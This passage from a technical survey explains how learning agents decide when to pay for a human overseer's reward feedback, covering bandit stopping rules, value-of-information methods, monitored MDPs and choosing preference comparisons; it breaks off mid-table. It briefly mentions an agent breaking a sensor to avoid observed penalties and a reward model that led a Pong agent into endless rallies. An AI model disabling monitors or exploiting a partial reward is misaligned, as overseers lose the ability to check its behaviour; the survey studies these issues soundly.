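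In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) study an agent that loses some utility with each sample it takes before making one final choice. They prove that the optimal rule takes a sample whenever the myopic rule would, so the myopic rule can stop too early but never too late.

They also prove limits on how much an optimal agent asks. The expected number of samples is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a sample. In the example, knowing B's exact success rate would be worth about 51 over 1,000 rounds, so at c = 2 the agent should make no more than 26 queries on average. A second result caps the number of samples when one option's average is already known. In the example, the cap is 115 queries, whatever the answers. The myopic value of the first query is 0, far below the 51 that perfect information would be worth. *Learning to select computations*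 (2017) uses the myopic value and the value of perfect information as lower and upper limits on what a sample is worth, and trains a program to estimate where the true value lies between them.

### Rules for choosing when to stop

An agent could find the exact answer by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last round and computes the best action for every belief the agent might hold in each round. When rewards are 0 or 1, a belief consists of a count of successes and a count of failures for each option. Krueger and colleagues put the number of beliefs on the order of n^(2K) for n rounds and K options. That is around 10¹² with two options and 1,000 rounds, and around 10⁴⁸ with six options and 10,000 rounds, so exact solutions are practical only for very small problems.

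In ordinary bandit problems, an agent can compute a score for each option separately and choose the highest. Hay and colleagues show with an example that no such score can work when gathering information reduces the agent's reward, because the value of looking at one option depends on the others. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and option 3 has a known value. Learning the exact value of option 1 or option 2 reduces the agent's reward by 0.2. If option 3 is worth 0, the agent should look at option 1, which might turn out better than option 2's average of 1. If option 3 is worth 1, the agent should look at option 2 first, because it can choose option 3 instead if option 2 turns out to be worth 0.25.

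The knowledge gradient is a simpler method that estimates how much the next observation will improve the final choice. *Optimal Learning* (Powell and Ryzhov, 2018) describes it as looking one step ahead, so its basic form has the myopic flaw. A version that looks several steps ahead would value two answers about B at 20. Krueger and colleagues note that looking further ahead is manageable when beliefs follow the normal distribution, but they knew of no efficient way to do it for rewards of 0 or 1 and used a normal approximation in their experiments.

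The agent can also fix the number of queries in advance. Tucker and colleagues show how to derive this number from a bandit algorithm's performance guarantee. Suppose the algorithm loses at most B√m over m observed rounds and does no worse per round after it stops observing. Its total regret is then at most

cm + nB/√m.

The first term is the cost of the queries and the second is the loss from inferior choices. The sum is smallest at m = (nB/2c)^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds and B = 1, this gives 184 queries at c = 2 and about 22 at c = 50. The rule is easy to apply and achieves the best possible growth rate, but it ignores the answers, so the agent asks just as often when one option is obviously better. The guarantees are also conservative. With the value of B that Tucker and colleagues used in their tests, an agent choosing between two options at c = 1 would query in about 3,200 of 10,000 rounds.

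The mind-changing cost heuristic of Krueger and colleagues responds to the answers and is quick to compute. It compares the cost of changing the agent's mind with the loss the agent risks by stopping now. The agent queries if and only if

c · m̂ < α · Regret̂ₙ(î).

Here î is the option that currently looks best. Regret̂ₙ(î) is the loss the agent expects, given its belief, if it commits to î for all the remaining rounds. This is the same as the value of perfect information over those rounds. The number m̂ estimates how many queries in a row it would take to bring the second-best option level with the best:

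m̂ = max{1, ⌈2 · minᵢ((Tᵢ + 1) · Δ̂ᵢ)²⌉}.

Tᵢ is the number of observations of option i, Δ̂ᵢ is the estimated gap between option i and the best option, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Each new answer changes an option's estimate less as observations accumulate, so m̂ grows with Tᵢ. The constant α sets how readily the agent asks. If the condition holds, a standard bandit algorithm picks the option to try, and the agent queries that option. Otherwise the agent commits to î and never queries again.

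In the earlier example, the gap is 0.1 and the agent has not yet queried B, so m̂ is 1, which is correct because one success would bring B level with A. The expected loss from committing to A is 51. With α = 0.1, the agent compares c with 5.1, so it queries when c = 2 and commits when c = 50. Unlike the myopic agent, it counts what later queries might reveal as part of the first query's value.

### How the rules perform

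Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 over 10,000 rounds, at query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with three other rules: the knowledge gradient, querying in round t with probability 1/t, and querying until a bandit algorithm called DMED has narrowed the choice to one option. The last two ignore the query cost, and both sometimes did badly. The 1/t rule makes about ten queries in 10,000 rounds, whether the total cost is 20 or 500. The heuristic never quite beat the best of the other rules, but its performance was more reliable across the two costs.

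A second test, at c = 2, used six options with average rewards of 0.7 for one, 0.5 for another and 0.4 for the other four. Krueger and colleagues compared the heuristic at various values of α with DMED stopped at various fixed times. The heuristic had slightly lower average regret and was much less sensitive to α than DMED was to its stopping time. This matters because a designer who does not know the rewards cannot tune a stopping time to them.

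Tucker and colleagues later found limits to this robustness. They compared the heuristic with their own rules on bandits with two options, varying the gap between the options, the number of rounds and the query cost c. One of their rules, Worth-it-Width, stops when the agent is confident either that it knows the better option or that the two are too close for finding the better one to be worthwhile. Another, Delta Max Regret, queries whenever an answer would lower an upper bound on the remaining loss by more than c. Every answer lowers this bound a little, so the rule can look one step ahead without treating the first query as worthless.

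At c = 1, the mind-changing heuristic committed earlier than these rules and was much more likely to commit to the wrong option. These mistakes did little harm when the gap was small or the horizon short, but Delta Max Regret did better with larger gaps and longer horizons. Tucker and colleagues tested query costs from 0.01 to 100 and found that the heuristic did worse than Worth-it-Width and the fixed rule at costs of 1 or less, and better at higher costs. They set α to 0.1, so the agent stopped asking unless its expected loss was more than ten times the cost of changing its mind, which probably explains some of the early mistakes.

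Their tests also showed that the agent must choose carefully which option to query. One simple rule, which used a standard bandit algorithm and stopped asking once one option was clearly ahead, did about as badly as querying in every round. The algorithm rarely tried the inferior option, so it never collected enough evidence to rule it out. When the query cost c is much larger than the gaps in reward between options, the reward lost by trying an inferior option is negligible by comparison, so the agent should query whichever option gives it the most information.

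All these rules depend on the number of rounds, which is often uncertain in practice. Tucker and colleagues handled this by starting with a guess and doubling it each time the agent passed it. This did not hurt performance in their experiments. An agent that has stopped asking may start again after a doubling, since answers are more valuable when more rounds remain.

### Varying costs, contexts and changing rewards

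A single query cost is often unrealistic. An expert may need seconds to judge a short factual reply and an hour to check a long proof. Schur and colleagues let each option have its own query cost. They show that when an answer about one option gives no information about the others, worst-case regret grows as the cube root of the summed query costs times n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do much better. If all K options cost c to query, the regret is about (Kc)^(1/3) · n^(2/3). The earlier guarantee for Worth-it-Width and similar rules grew faster with K. For 50 options, the new result reduces the factor due to K from about 14 to about 4.

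They also analyse problems in which the gaps stay fixed as the number of rounds, n, grows. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of n, because the agent eventually becomes confident enough to stop asking. An inferior option with gap Δ contributes an amount proportional to (Δ + c)/Δ². For a gap of 0.1, this expression equals 10 when observations are free (c = 0) and 210 when c = 2. Confirming the best option adds an amount proportional to c divided by the square of the smallest gap.

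When similar options have similar rewards, the agent can learn about an option with a high query cost by querying similar options with lower query costs. One of the algorithms that Schur and colleagues propose does this. In simulations with 50 options, they raised the query cost of a single option. This algorithm's regret hardly changed, while the regret of the fixed rule and Worth-it-Width rose. Those two rules were designed for a single query cost and had to treat every option as if it had the highest one, which gave the new algorithm an advantage in the comparison.

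In many applications, the agent also receives information about the context of each round, such as which user is visiting a website. Tucker and colleagues adapted Delta Max Regret to this case and tested it on records of articles shown on Yahoo's front page. It performed as well as a model trained on all the available data with no penalty for asking. The fixed rule did poorly because it asked more often than necessary.

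*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues, 2014) began a related line of work that does not assume rewards follow fixed distributions. In its model, an adversary may set the rewards, and the agent can pay c per option to observe rewards, including those of options it did not choose. The worst-case regret still grows as n^(2/3), so observing other options does not remove the extra regret from having to pay for information.

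An agent facing an adversary cannot safely stop asking, because the best option may change after its last query. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) gives an algorithm that handles both adversarial rewards and rewards drawn from fixed distributions, without knowing which it faces. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) extends this to rewards that depend on a context described by d numbers, and gives two algorithms. Against an adversary, their regret is about (cKd)^(1/3) · n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. If the rewards follow fixed distributions, the agent asks less and less often. One algorithm's regret then grows only with the logarithm of n, but its guarantee weakens when some contexts are very rare. The other avoids this problem, but its regret grows somewhat faster with n.

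## Deciding where to ask in a task with many steps

An agent that stops asking in a bandit has no reason to start again, because every later round presents the same choice. In an MDP, the next step may present a different choice, so the agent has to decide where to ask as well as when to stop.

### Rewards that every policy collects

Krueger and colleagues call a state or action unavoidable if the agent will encounter it no matter how it acts, like the starting board in chess. Schulze and Evans use two small tasks to show how unavoidable states and actions affect querying. In both, the agent knows where each action leads but not what reward it gives. In Late Fork, the agent has only one action available in each state until the end, where it chooses between two. In Early Fork, the agent chooses first and then follows one of two separate paths.

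Suppose Late Fork has two unavoidable actions before the choice, with rewards r₀ and r₁. The return is r₀ + r₁ plus the reward for the final action. Since r₀ + r₁ is the same whichever final action the agent chooses, only the two final rewards are worth asking about. In Early Fork, every reward belongs to one path or the other, so any of them could change which path has the higher total, and the agent should ask about them all.

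The right places to ask therefore depend on the transitions, which the agent can learn without querying the human. Krueger and colleagues point out that the best agent will sometimes explore the layout of a task before it asks about any rewards, and that it may also stop asking for a while and then start again. In Late Fork, for example, it queries at the fork, does not query during the first steps of the next episode, and may query again when it returns to the fork.

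Skipping questions about unavoidable rewards makes sense only if the answers would reveal nothing about other rewards. If an unavoidable action resembled one of the two final actions, asking about its reward could help the agent choose between them.

### Why standard exploration methods never ask

Many reinforcement learning methods explore by optimism. The agent raises its estimate of every uncertain reward and follows the policy that would be best if the raised estimates were true. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent lowers an estimate that is too high once it tries the action and sees the actual reward. In ARL, the optimistic agent plans as if it already knew the rewards and had nothing to gain from a query, so it never asks and its estimates stay high.

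In *Beyond Optimism*, the corridor with the monitoring button has a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. An optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value and never presses the button, so it collects the nearer coin in every episode and doesn't find out that the other is better. Visible rewards elsewhere don't necessarily help. If every empty cell gave a visible penalty that grew with the distance to the large coin, the agent would still take the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

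Thompson sampling fails for the same reason. The agent draws one candidate MDP at random from its belief and acts as if that candidate were the true one. Different draws lead it to try different actions, but it treats the rewards in each draw as known, so it doesn't ask.

In temporal-difference learning, which includes the widely used Q-learning algorithm, the agent estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of the next state. An action always scores c less with a query than without one, so the agent learns to avoid querying. Random exploration produces a few queries early on, but too few if the agent needs many answers about the same action.

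Standard reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of being in a state, but the benefit of an answer depends on what the agent knows when it reaches that state. A designer can keep a standard method for choosing actions and add a separate rule for when to ask, as Krueger and colleagues did. Schulze and Evans instead made the agent's knowledge part of the state.

### Setting a number of queries for each action

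Krueger and colleagues used Thompson sampling to choose actions. Their simplest query rule was to ask about each action in each state the first N times the agent takes it. Their Simulated Query Rollout method chooses N by drawing environments from the agent's belief, simulating the agent's performance over all the episodes for each candidate N, and picking the one with the best average result. These simulations are slow, so the method can compare only a few candidates. A faster version assumes that the agent can learn about a reward without travelling to the state. The agent can rerun this version before every episode to adjust N to the time left.

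A single N still wastes queries on unavoidable actions. Krueger and colleagues therefore also tried giving action a in state s its own number:

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c.

E is the number of episodes left, and k sets how readily the agent asks. VOI is the expected gain per episode from knowing the action's average reward exactly. VOI was estimated in two ways. Greedy VOI compares the current agent with the same agent after it has learned that one reward. Omniscient VOI compares an agent that knows every reward with one that knows all but that one.

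Suppose each episode starts with an unavoidable step and then offers two routes. The agent knows that route A is worth 1.6. Route B has two steps, and the average reward of each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Route B has an expected value of 1, so the agent takes route A.

If the agent learned that one step of route B was worth 1, the route's expected value would rise only to 1.5, and the agent would still take route A. Greedy VOI is therefore 0 for both steps, and the agent never asks. The same flaw makes a myopic agent stop too early in a bandit. Omniscient VOI assumes the agent already knows the other step's reward. With probability 1/4, both steps are worth 1, and learning the missing reward lets the agent gain 0.4 by switching to route B, so the omniscient VOI is 0.1. With 100 episodes left, c = 2 and k = 1, the formula allows 100 × 0.1 / 2 = 5 queries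 about each step of route B. With 20 episodes left, it allows one query about each, and it never allows any about the unavoidable first step.

The example also shows how the omniscient estimate can lead the agent to query too much. Ten queries use up 20 units of reward, but knowing both rewards exactly would gain only 0.1 per episode, or 10 over 100 episodes. The formula counts the same gain once for each step. Even with a single unknown reward, setting k = 1 lets the agent give up as much reward on queries as it would gain from perfect knowledge.

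Krueger and colleagues tested their methods over 4,096 episodes at query costs of 1 and 10, with agents that knew the transitions. The environments were a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, a "long-Y" in which a long path of unavoidable states splits in two at the end, and a 4 × 4 grid with rewards along the diagonal. The VOI methods did better in the long-Y because they didn't ask about unavoidable states. The faster rollout method did better in the chain and the grid. In the chain, the VOI methods collected more reward, but their higher query costs outweighed the gain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller k might help.

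The VOI methods also asked relatively little in the early episodes, when answers would have stayed useful the longest. In the tests, they estimated VOI from a single environment drawn from the belief. In many such draws, learning a reward makes no difference, even if it is worth knowing on average. In the chain, an agent that never asked did remarkably well at the higher query cost, probably because its initial belief was optimistic and the task was hard. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating these results as a rigorous evaluation.

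### Planning over beliefs

Schulze and Evans turn ARL into an ordinary planning problem by pairing each state with the agent's belief. In the example above, an agent at the choice of routes is in one combined state if it knows nothing about route B, and in another if it has learned that the route's first step is worth 1. A query is an action that subtracts c from the agent's reward and moves it to a combined state with a different belief. The result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and its best policy is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return given the agent's initial belief.

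There are far too many combined states to solve this MDP exactly except in tiny tasks. Schulze and Evans therefore started from BAMCP, a tree search algorithm that Guez, Silver and Dayan introduced in 2012 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Before each real action, the agent runs many simulations:

1. It draws a complete MDP from its belief.
2. It moves through a tree of possible futures, choosing actions with or without queries. It favours those with high estimated values and those it has rarely tried.
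3. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new node. A simple policy then picks the remaining actions, in what is called a rollout.
4. It adds up the simulated rewards, subtracts the query costs, and averages the total into its estimates for the actions it took within the tree.

The agent then takes the real action with the highest estimate. With enough simulations, its behaviour approaches the Bayes-optimal policy. In practice, agents using BAMCP made far too few queries. The agent makes a real query only if simulated queries lead to higher returns, which requires the rollouts to use the simulated answers. But the rollouts use a Q-learner that learns only from real rewards, so it has learned nothing until the agent makes real queries. Even if one option in a simulated bandit has given a large reward ten times out of ten, the rollout is no more likely than before to choose it.

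Schulze and Evans made two changes and called the result BAMCP++. First, it runs several rollouts from a new node before comparing the actions available there, so that a few unlucky rollouts don't rule out a query. Second, it gives each simulation its own copy of the Q-learner, which keeps learning from the simulated answers over repeated episodes. The rollout can then benefit from a simulated query as a real agent would from a real one, but each simulation takes longer.

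BAMCP and BAMCP++ were tested on a bandit with two options, which gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Each query subtracted 0.5 from the agent's return, and both algorithms ran 200,000 simulations per decision. For horizons above 15 rounds, BAMCP++ earned about as much as an agent that always chose the better option and made three queries, while BAMCP's returns were closer to those of random choice. With 30 rounds, a Bayes-optimal agent would certainly query in the first few rounds, but BAMCP almost never did.

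BAMCP++ had trouble with shorter horizons. With 12 rounds, asking is still optimal, but only if the agent makes almost no mistakes afterwards. Most simulations that begin with a query contain such mistakes, so averaging over them underestimates the value of asking. With 15 rounds, the algorithm still wrongly valued not asking above asking after 100,000 simulations. The same problem occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning. In a task where the agent must complete a loop to reach the best reward, BAMCP did well with loops of four steps, but with longer loops it performed only as well as a simple Q-learner.

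In a Late Fork task with two unavoidable steps, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible return once it had more than 17 episodes. It also asked in the right places, with a positive probability of querying at the fork and zero probability at the unavoidable steps.

The next table shows average total returns on larger tasks, all with a query cost of 0.5. First-N queries the first N times it takes each action in each state, and the mind-changing heuristic adapts the bandit rule to MDPs. Both use Q-learning to choose actions. The random MDPs had five states and three actions. The fork tasks have a maximum return of 1 per episode before query costs, and their size parameter sets the length of the path.

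| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late Fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Late Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 25.9 | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Early Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
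| Early Fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 41.2 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Early Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

On the random MDPs, BAMCP++ earned more reward than First-N without asking more, which suggests that it chose its queries better. It had an advantage there because its initial belief was the distribution that Schulze and Evans used to generate the tasks. It also did better on every fork task with 30 episodes, but First-N did better on all of them with 50 episodes. The differences on Late Fork were small compared with the variation in First-N's results. On the largest Early Fork task, First-N led by ten points. That task has ten states and lasts 250 steps, and BAMCP++ had to search its much larger tree of possible futures with the same number of simulations.

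A longer horizon also gives First-N more time to benefit from its indiscriminate early queries. Schulze and Evans add that the tests suited First-N because all the rewards were 0 or 1. This limits how noisy the rewards can be, so one value of N worked well in every test. If some rewards were much noisier than others, a good agent would have to ask about the noisier ones many more times, which a fixed N doesn't allow.

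### Paying to observe the state

Researchers have also studied agents that always see their rewards but must give up some reward to see what state they are in. In Bellinger and colleagues' algorithm, the agent picks an action and decides whether to measure the resulting state. If it doesn't measure, it guesses the state from its own model of the transitions and uses that guess to choose its next action.

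One example is a chain of five states with a reward at the end. In its first episode, an agent that moves at random tries each action an average of four times in the first state, three in the second, two in the third and once in the fourth. If actions always have the same effect, one try is enough to learn where an action leads. The agent can therefore stop measuring after about one episode, although Q-learning needs about four episodes before the reward at the end affects its estimates for the first state.

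The algorithm uses Q-learning and treats an action with a measurement and the same action without one as separate actions. The measured versions start with slightly higher values, so the agent measures at first. Measurement costs gradually lower those values, and the agent shifts to relying on its model. A similar decline ruins a Q-learner in ARL, but here the agent still sees its rewards, so it gets some warning if poor guesses lead it to worse actions. In four test environments, the algorithm learned about as fast as two standard methods and earned more after measurement costs. Some advantage was expected, because the standard methods had to measure at every step.

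*Act-Then-Measure* (2023) studies a similar model, in which the agent chooses with each action whether to observe the state. It shows that an agent that considers only the most likely next state can misjudge an unobserved action by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, if an action leads to safe ground with probability 0.6 and into a pit with probability 0.4, such an agent would ignore the pit.

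An agent that skips a state measurement can make a mistake on the next step, whereas skipping a reward query only slows its learning. If actions have random effects, the agent may need to keep measuring the state forever, but it can eventually stop asking about rewards that don't change. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, survey work on choosing when to measure the state and test a neural network agent on tasks including the Atari game Pong. They name materials design, medicine and planetary exploration as areas where measurements can be expensive.

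### When the agent can't always ask

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a monitor that governs which rewards the agent sees. The agent may have to do something before it can see a reward, and even then it may not see it. The environment has states, actions and rewards as usual, and the monitor has its own. At each step, the agent picks one action for the environment and one for the monitor, and it tries to maximise the sum of both rewards, including those it can't see. ARL is the special case in which the monitor has one state and two actions. Asking reveals the environment reward and gives a monitor reward of −c, while not asking gives a monitor reward of 0 and leaves the environment reward hidden.

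Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in some of the rooms. The monitor's state might include whether the owner is at home and whether a sensor is working. The robot can then plan to try unfamiliar actions when the owner is home or when it is in a room with a working sensor. It gains nothing by breaking a sensor, because penalties still count when they go unobserved.

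*Beyond Optimism* proposes an exploration method for this setting that doesn't depend on rewards. The agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often. If it has tried this combination N times in t steps, it goes there whenever (log t)/N is above a set threshold, and otherwise it follows the best policy it knows. After 1,000 steps, the ratio is about 3.5 for a combination it has tried twice and 0.07 for one it has tried 100 times. To learn how to reach each combination, the agent keeps a separate set of values for it, with an artificial reward of 1 for arriving. The agent can always see this reward, so it can learn these values even when the monitor returns a blank.

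The paper proves that the share of time spent exploring falls towards zero and that the agent's behaviour approaches the best policy. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it can observe every reward under some conditions, and that any reward it sees is the true one. The paper tests the method on small grids with five kinds of monitor. In one, the agent could ask at any time. In others, it had to press a button, find out which of several experts was available, or complete a sequence of steps. The new method was the only one to find the best policy in most runs for every grid and monitor. Hiding nonzero rewards at random half the time was enough to make the standard methods settle on worse policies.

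These results measure the quality of the policy the agent learned, but not what it gave up while learning. The method tries every combination about equally often, including queries about unavoidable rewards. It overcomes the failure of optimism, but it doesn't assess which queries are worth making.

### Rewards that the agent can never see

For tasks in which some rewards are never observable, Kazemipour and colleagues set a weaker goal than finding the best policy. They look for the policy whose worst result is best, across all the reward functions that fit everything the agent could ever observe. Suppose an agent can go up to collect gold, right to meet a snake, or left to something it can never see. Left might lead to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but it might also lead to a snake, so the agent goes up.

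An agent that assumed the worst about unseen rewards from the start would never learn about those that are merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between "observe" episodes, in which the agent looks for rewards it hasn't seen yet, and "optimize" episodes, in which it pursues a high return. In the optimize episodes, the agent gives every unseen reward the lowest possible value but remains optimistic about the other things it is still learning.

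The incentive to look for an unseen reward is an upper estimate of the probability of seeing it on the next try. After n failed attempts, this estimate is 1 − exp(−β/n), where β sets the agent's persistence. With β = 3, it is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after 100. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so the agent looks less and less often but never stops.

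Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first limit on how long learning takes in a monitored MDP. With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε below the target is at most on the order of

|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of combined states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and γ is the discount factor. The last term, ρ, is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If the agent sees a reward on only 5% of its attempts, the limit is 20 times larger than if it always sees it. They also show, for a simple bandit, that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ρ. The limit is too loose to predict actual learning times, because at the discount factor of 0.99 used in their experiments, the term (1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies it by ten billion.

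In the experiments, the algorithm beat the one from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and matched it on the other five. In a grid where the rewards of some harmful cells could never be observed, it learned to avoid those cells, while the older algorithm kept visiting them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the older algorithm would also eventually learn to avoid them if it started with pessimistic estimates. When they gave the new algorithm a model of the monitor in advance, it needed about 30% fewer steps in a task where the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. These scores again leave out the penalty for asking. Deciding when to give up on an unseen reward is a separate stopping problem, and Kazemipour and colleagues leave a better solution to future work.

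### Extending answers to new situations

All of these algorithms keep a separate record for each state, so the agent learns nothing about other states from an answer about one. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) used neural networks to let an agent apply what it had learned to similar states. The agent waters plants on a 10 × 10 grid. It earns a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for overwatering a plant and 0.2 for watering the bare floor. With eight plants, the task has more than 10²¹ states, too many to keep a separate record for each.

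In the first experiment, the agent could ask to see its reward, with 0.2 deducted each time it asked. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared three ways of handling a missing reward. An agent that counted it as zero kept asking, because watering a dry plant seemed worth 0.8 with a query and nothing without one. An agent that ignored steps with missing rewards learned to ask whenever it watered a plant. The third agent trained a reward model on the rewards it had seen and used the model's predictions to fill in the rest. It soon learned that watering was worth 1 without a query, stopped asking, and came close to the best possible return. Its early queries came from random exploration, and it did not calculate how useful the answers would be.

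In the second experiment, the agent could see rewards only in the left half of the room and couldn't ask for more. An agent that treats every state separately can't solve this task with certainty, since watering might be harmful on the right. The agent with the reward model watered plants properly in both halves, because the plants on the right looked the same and did need water.

The same ability to generalise led to mistakes when Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the right half only. The agent never saw the penalty of 1 for watering a cactus, and it watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants. It could have told them apart, because its input represented cacti differently from plants.

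One method makes the agent more cautious by training 500 reward models from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar for familiar objects and to differ for unfamiliar ones. At each training step, the method draws N of the models and improves the policy's average performance on the k that give it the lowest scores. In the test, the agent could see the rewards for plants and cacti on the left but met five new kinds of plant on the right. With a single reward model, it watered one of the new kinds about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants on the left. When the method drew ten models and used the five with the lowest scores, the agent watered that new kind about 80% less often and ordinary plants 17% to 30% more often. Using only the lowest of the ten changed these figures very little. The agent still watered the new kind nearly once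 per episode on average, without ever having seen the result.

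## Choosing which comparisons to show a person

A trained reward model lets an agent apply one answer to many situations, as in the plant-watering experiments. There, the agent's early queries came from random exploration. To choose better queries, it has to estimate in advance which answers it would learn most from. The usual query asks the overseer to compare two short clips of behaviour, and a thousand clips make 499,500 pairs. Contractors in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* took three to five seconds over each comparison. At four seconds each, one person would need about 23 days without a break to judge every pair.

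### Asking about past and imagined behaviour

In the original formulation of ARL, the agent can ask only about the action it is taking. With a reward model, it can ask about any behaviour it can show the overseer, because training needs only two clips and the overseer's choice between them. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side. The agent acted to earn the reward the model predicted, a program picked pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour for the overseer to compare, and training adjusted the model to fit all the answers so far. The overseer gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

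The clips can also come from old recordings, as in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), so the agent does not have to act while it learns the reward. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had a program compose new behaviours that obeyed the physics of the system. In a driving simulation, this method learned the reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their queries and methods that did not compose new behaviours.

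An agent that asks about imagined behaviour can find out what people think of a dangerous manoeuvre without performing it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) showed people simulated robot movements partly for this reason. A real robot would need a safety filter, so people would see only acceptable behaviour. A reward model trained on comparisons of only acceptable behaviour gives too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

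Old clips can become less useful for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points at the video game Pong but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. The model had learned only part of the reward, and the agent then reached situations that the comparisons didn't cover.

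### Three measures of uncertainty

Let ω stand for the parameters of the reward model. The agent has a belief over ω, often represented by a collection of models that all fit the answers so far. For a pair of clips A and B, each model gives a probability P(A | ω) that the overseer will prefer A, usually computed with the Bradley–Terry formula.

Ensemble disagreement treats each model's prediction as a vote. If a fraction p of the models predict that the overseer will prefer A, the pair's score is

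p(1 − p).

The score is highest when the vote splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous.

Volume removal, the rule of Sadigh and colleagues, favours the question whose answer should rule out the largest share of the candidate reward functions. Let P̄(A) be the average of P(A | ω) over the belief. For two clips, the score is

1 − P̄(A)² − P̄(B)².

Mutual information measures how many bits the answer should reveal about ω. Let H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability x. The score is

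H(P̄(A)) − average over ω of H(P(A | ω)).

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the overseer will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the true reward, because the overseer might find the choice difficult.

These rules can rank the same pairs very differently. Suppose the agent considers two reward models equally likely, and they make the following predictions for three pairs:

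| Pair | P(A) under each model | Disagreement | Volume removal | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical clips | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0003 bits |
| Clearly different clips | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| Clips with an obvious winner | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0 | 0.095 | 0 bits |

All three rules give a low score to the pair with an obvious winner. Only mutual information distinguishes pairs of almost identical clips, where the overseer would mostly be guessing, from pairs of clearly different ones.

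Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a robot learning how fast its owner would like it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. With volume removal, the robot splits the range in half by asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1, speeds nobody could tell apart. They also prove that a pair of identical clips gets the highest possible volume-removal score. The rule works in practice because the search for the best pair usually settles on another high-scoring pair.

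*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested the two rules on real users, giving each participant 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by mutual information. Mutual information led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and to faster learning.

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that choosing questions one at a time gives at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence, if the person answers about three times as many questions as that sequence contains. The proof relies on the fact that an answer never adds more information later than it would have added earlier. But an answer's value for a decision can increase after earlier answers, as in the bandit example, where the first answer about option B was worth nothing and the second a great deal.

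Bıyık and colleagues subtract a query cost from each question's mutual information and stop asking when no question has a positive result. This resembles the ARL rule of asking only when VOI exceeds c, but mutual information is measured in bits rather than units of reward. The designer therefore has to decide how much of the overseer's effort a bit is worth, even though some bits don't change what the agent does.

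In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons by how much several reward models disagreed about them. Their program trained three models on different random samples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They compared this rule with random selection on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, using simulated answers, and the rule did worse in some tasks. They called it a crude approximation and wrote that the agent should ideally choose queries by their expected value of information, citing Krueger and colleagues, but left this to later research.

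### Information that doesn't affect the decision

Choosing questions by their mutual information with the reward can also select a useless one. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and miss the pear, but one passes the apple and the other the corn, so the robot only needs to know whether the person prefers the apple or the corn.

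Suppose the robot believes that the cherry is worth either 3 more or 3 less than the pear, and that the apple is worth either 1 more or 1 less than the corn. It believes that both possibilities are equally likely for each pair and that the two differences are independent. The person answers according to the Bradley–Terry model.

| Comparison | Chance of a correct answer | Information about the reward | VOI per trip |
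|---|---|---|---|
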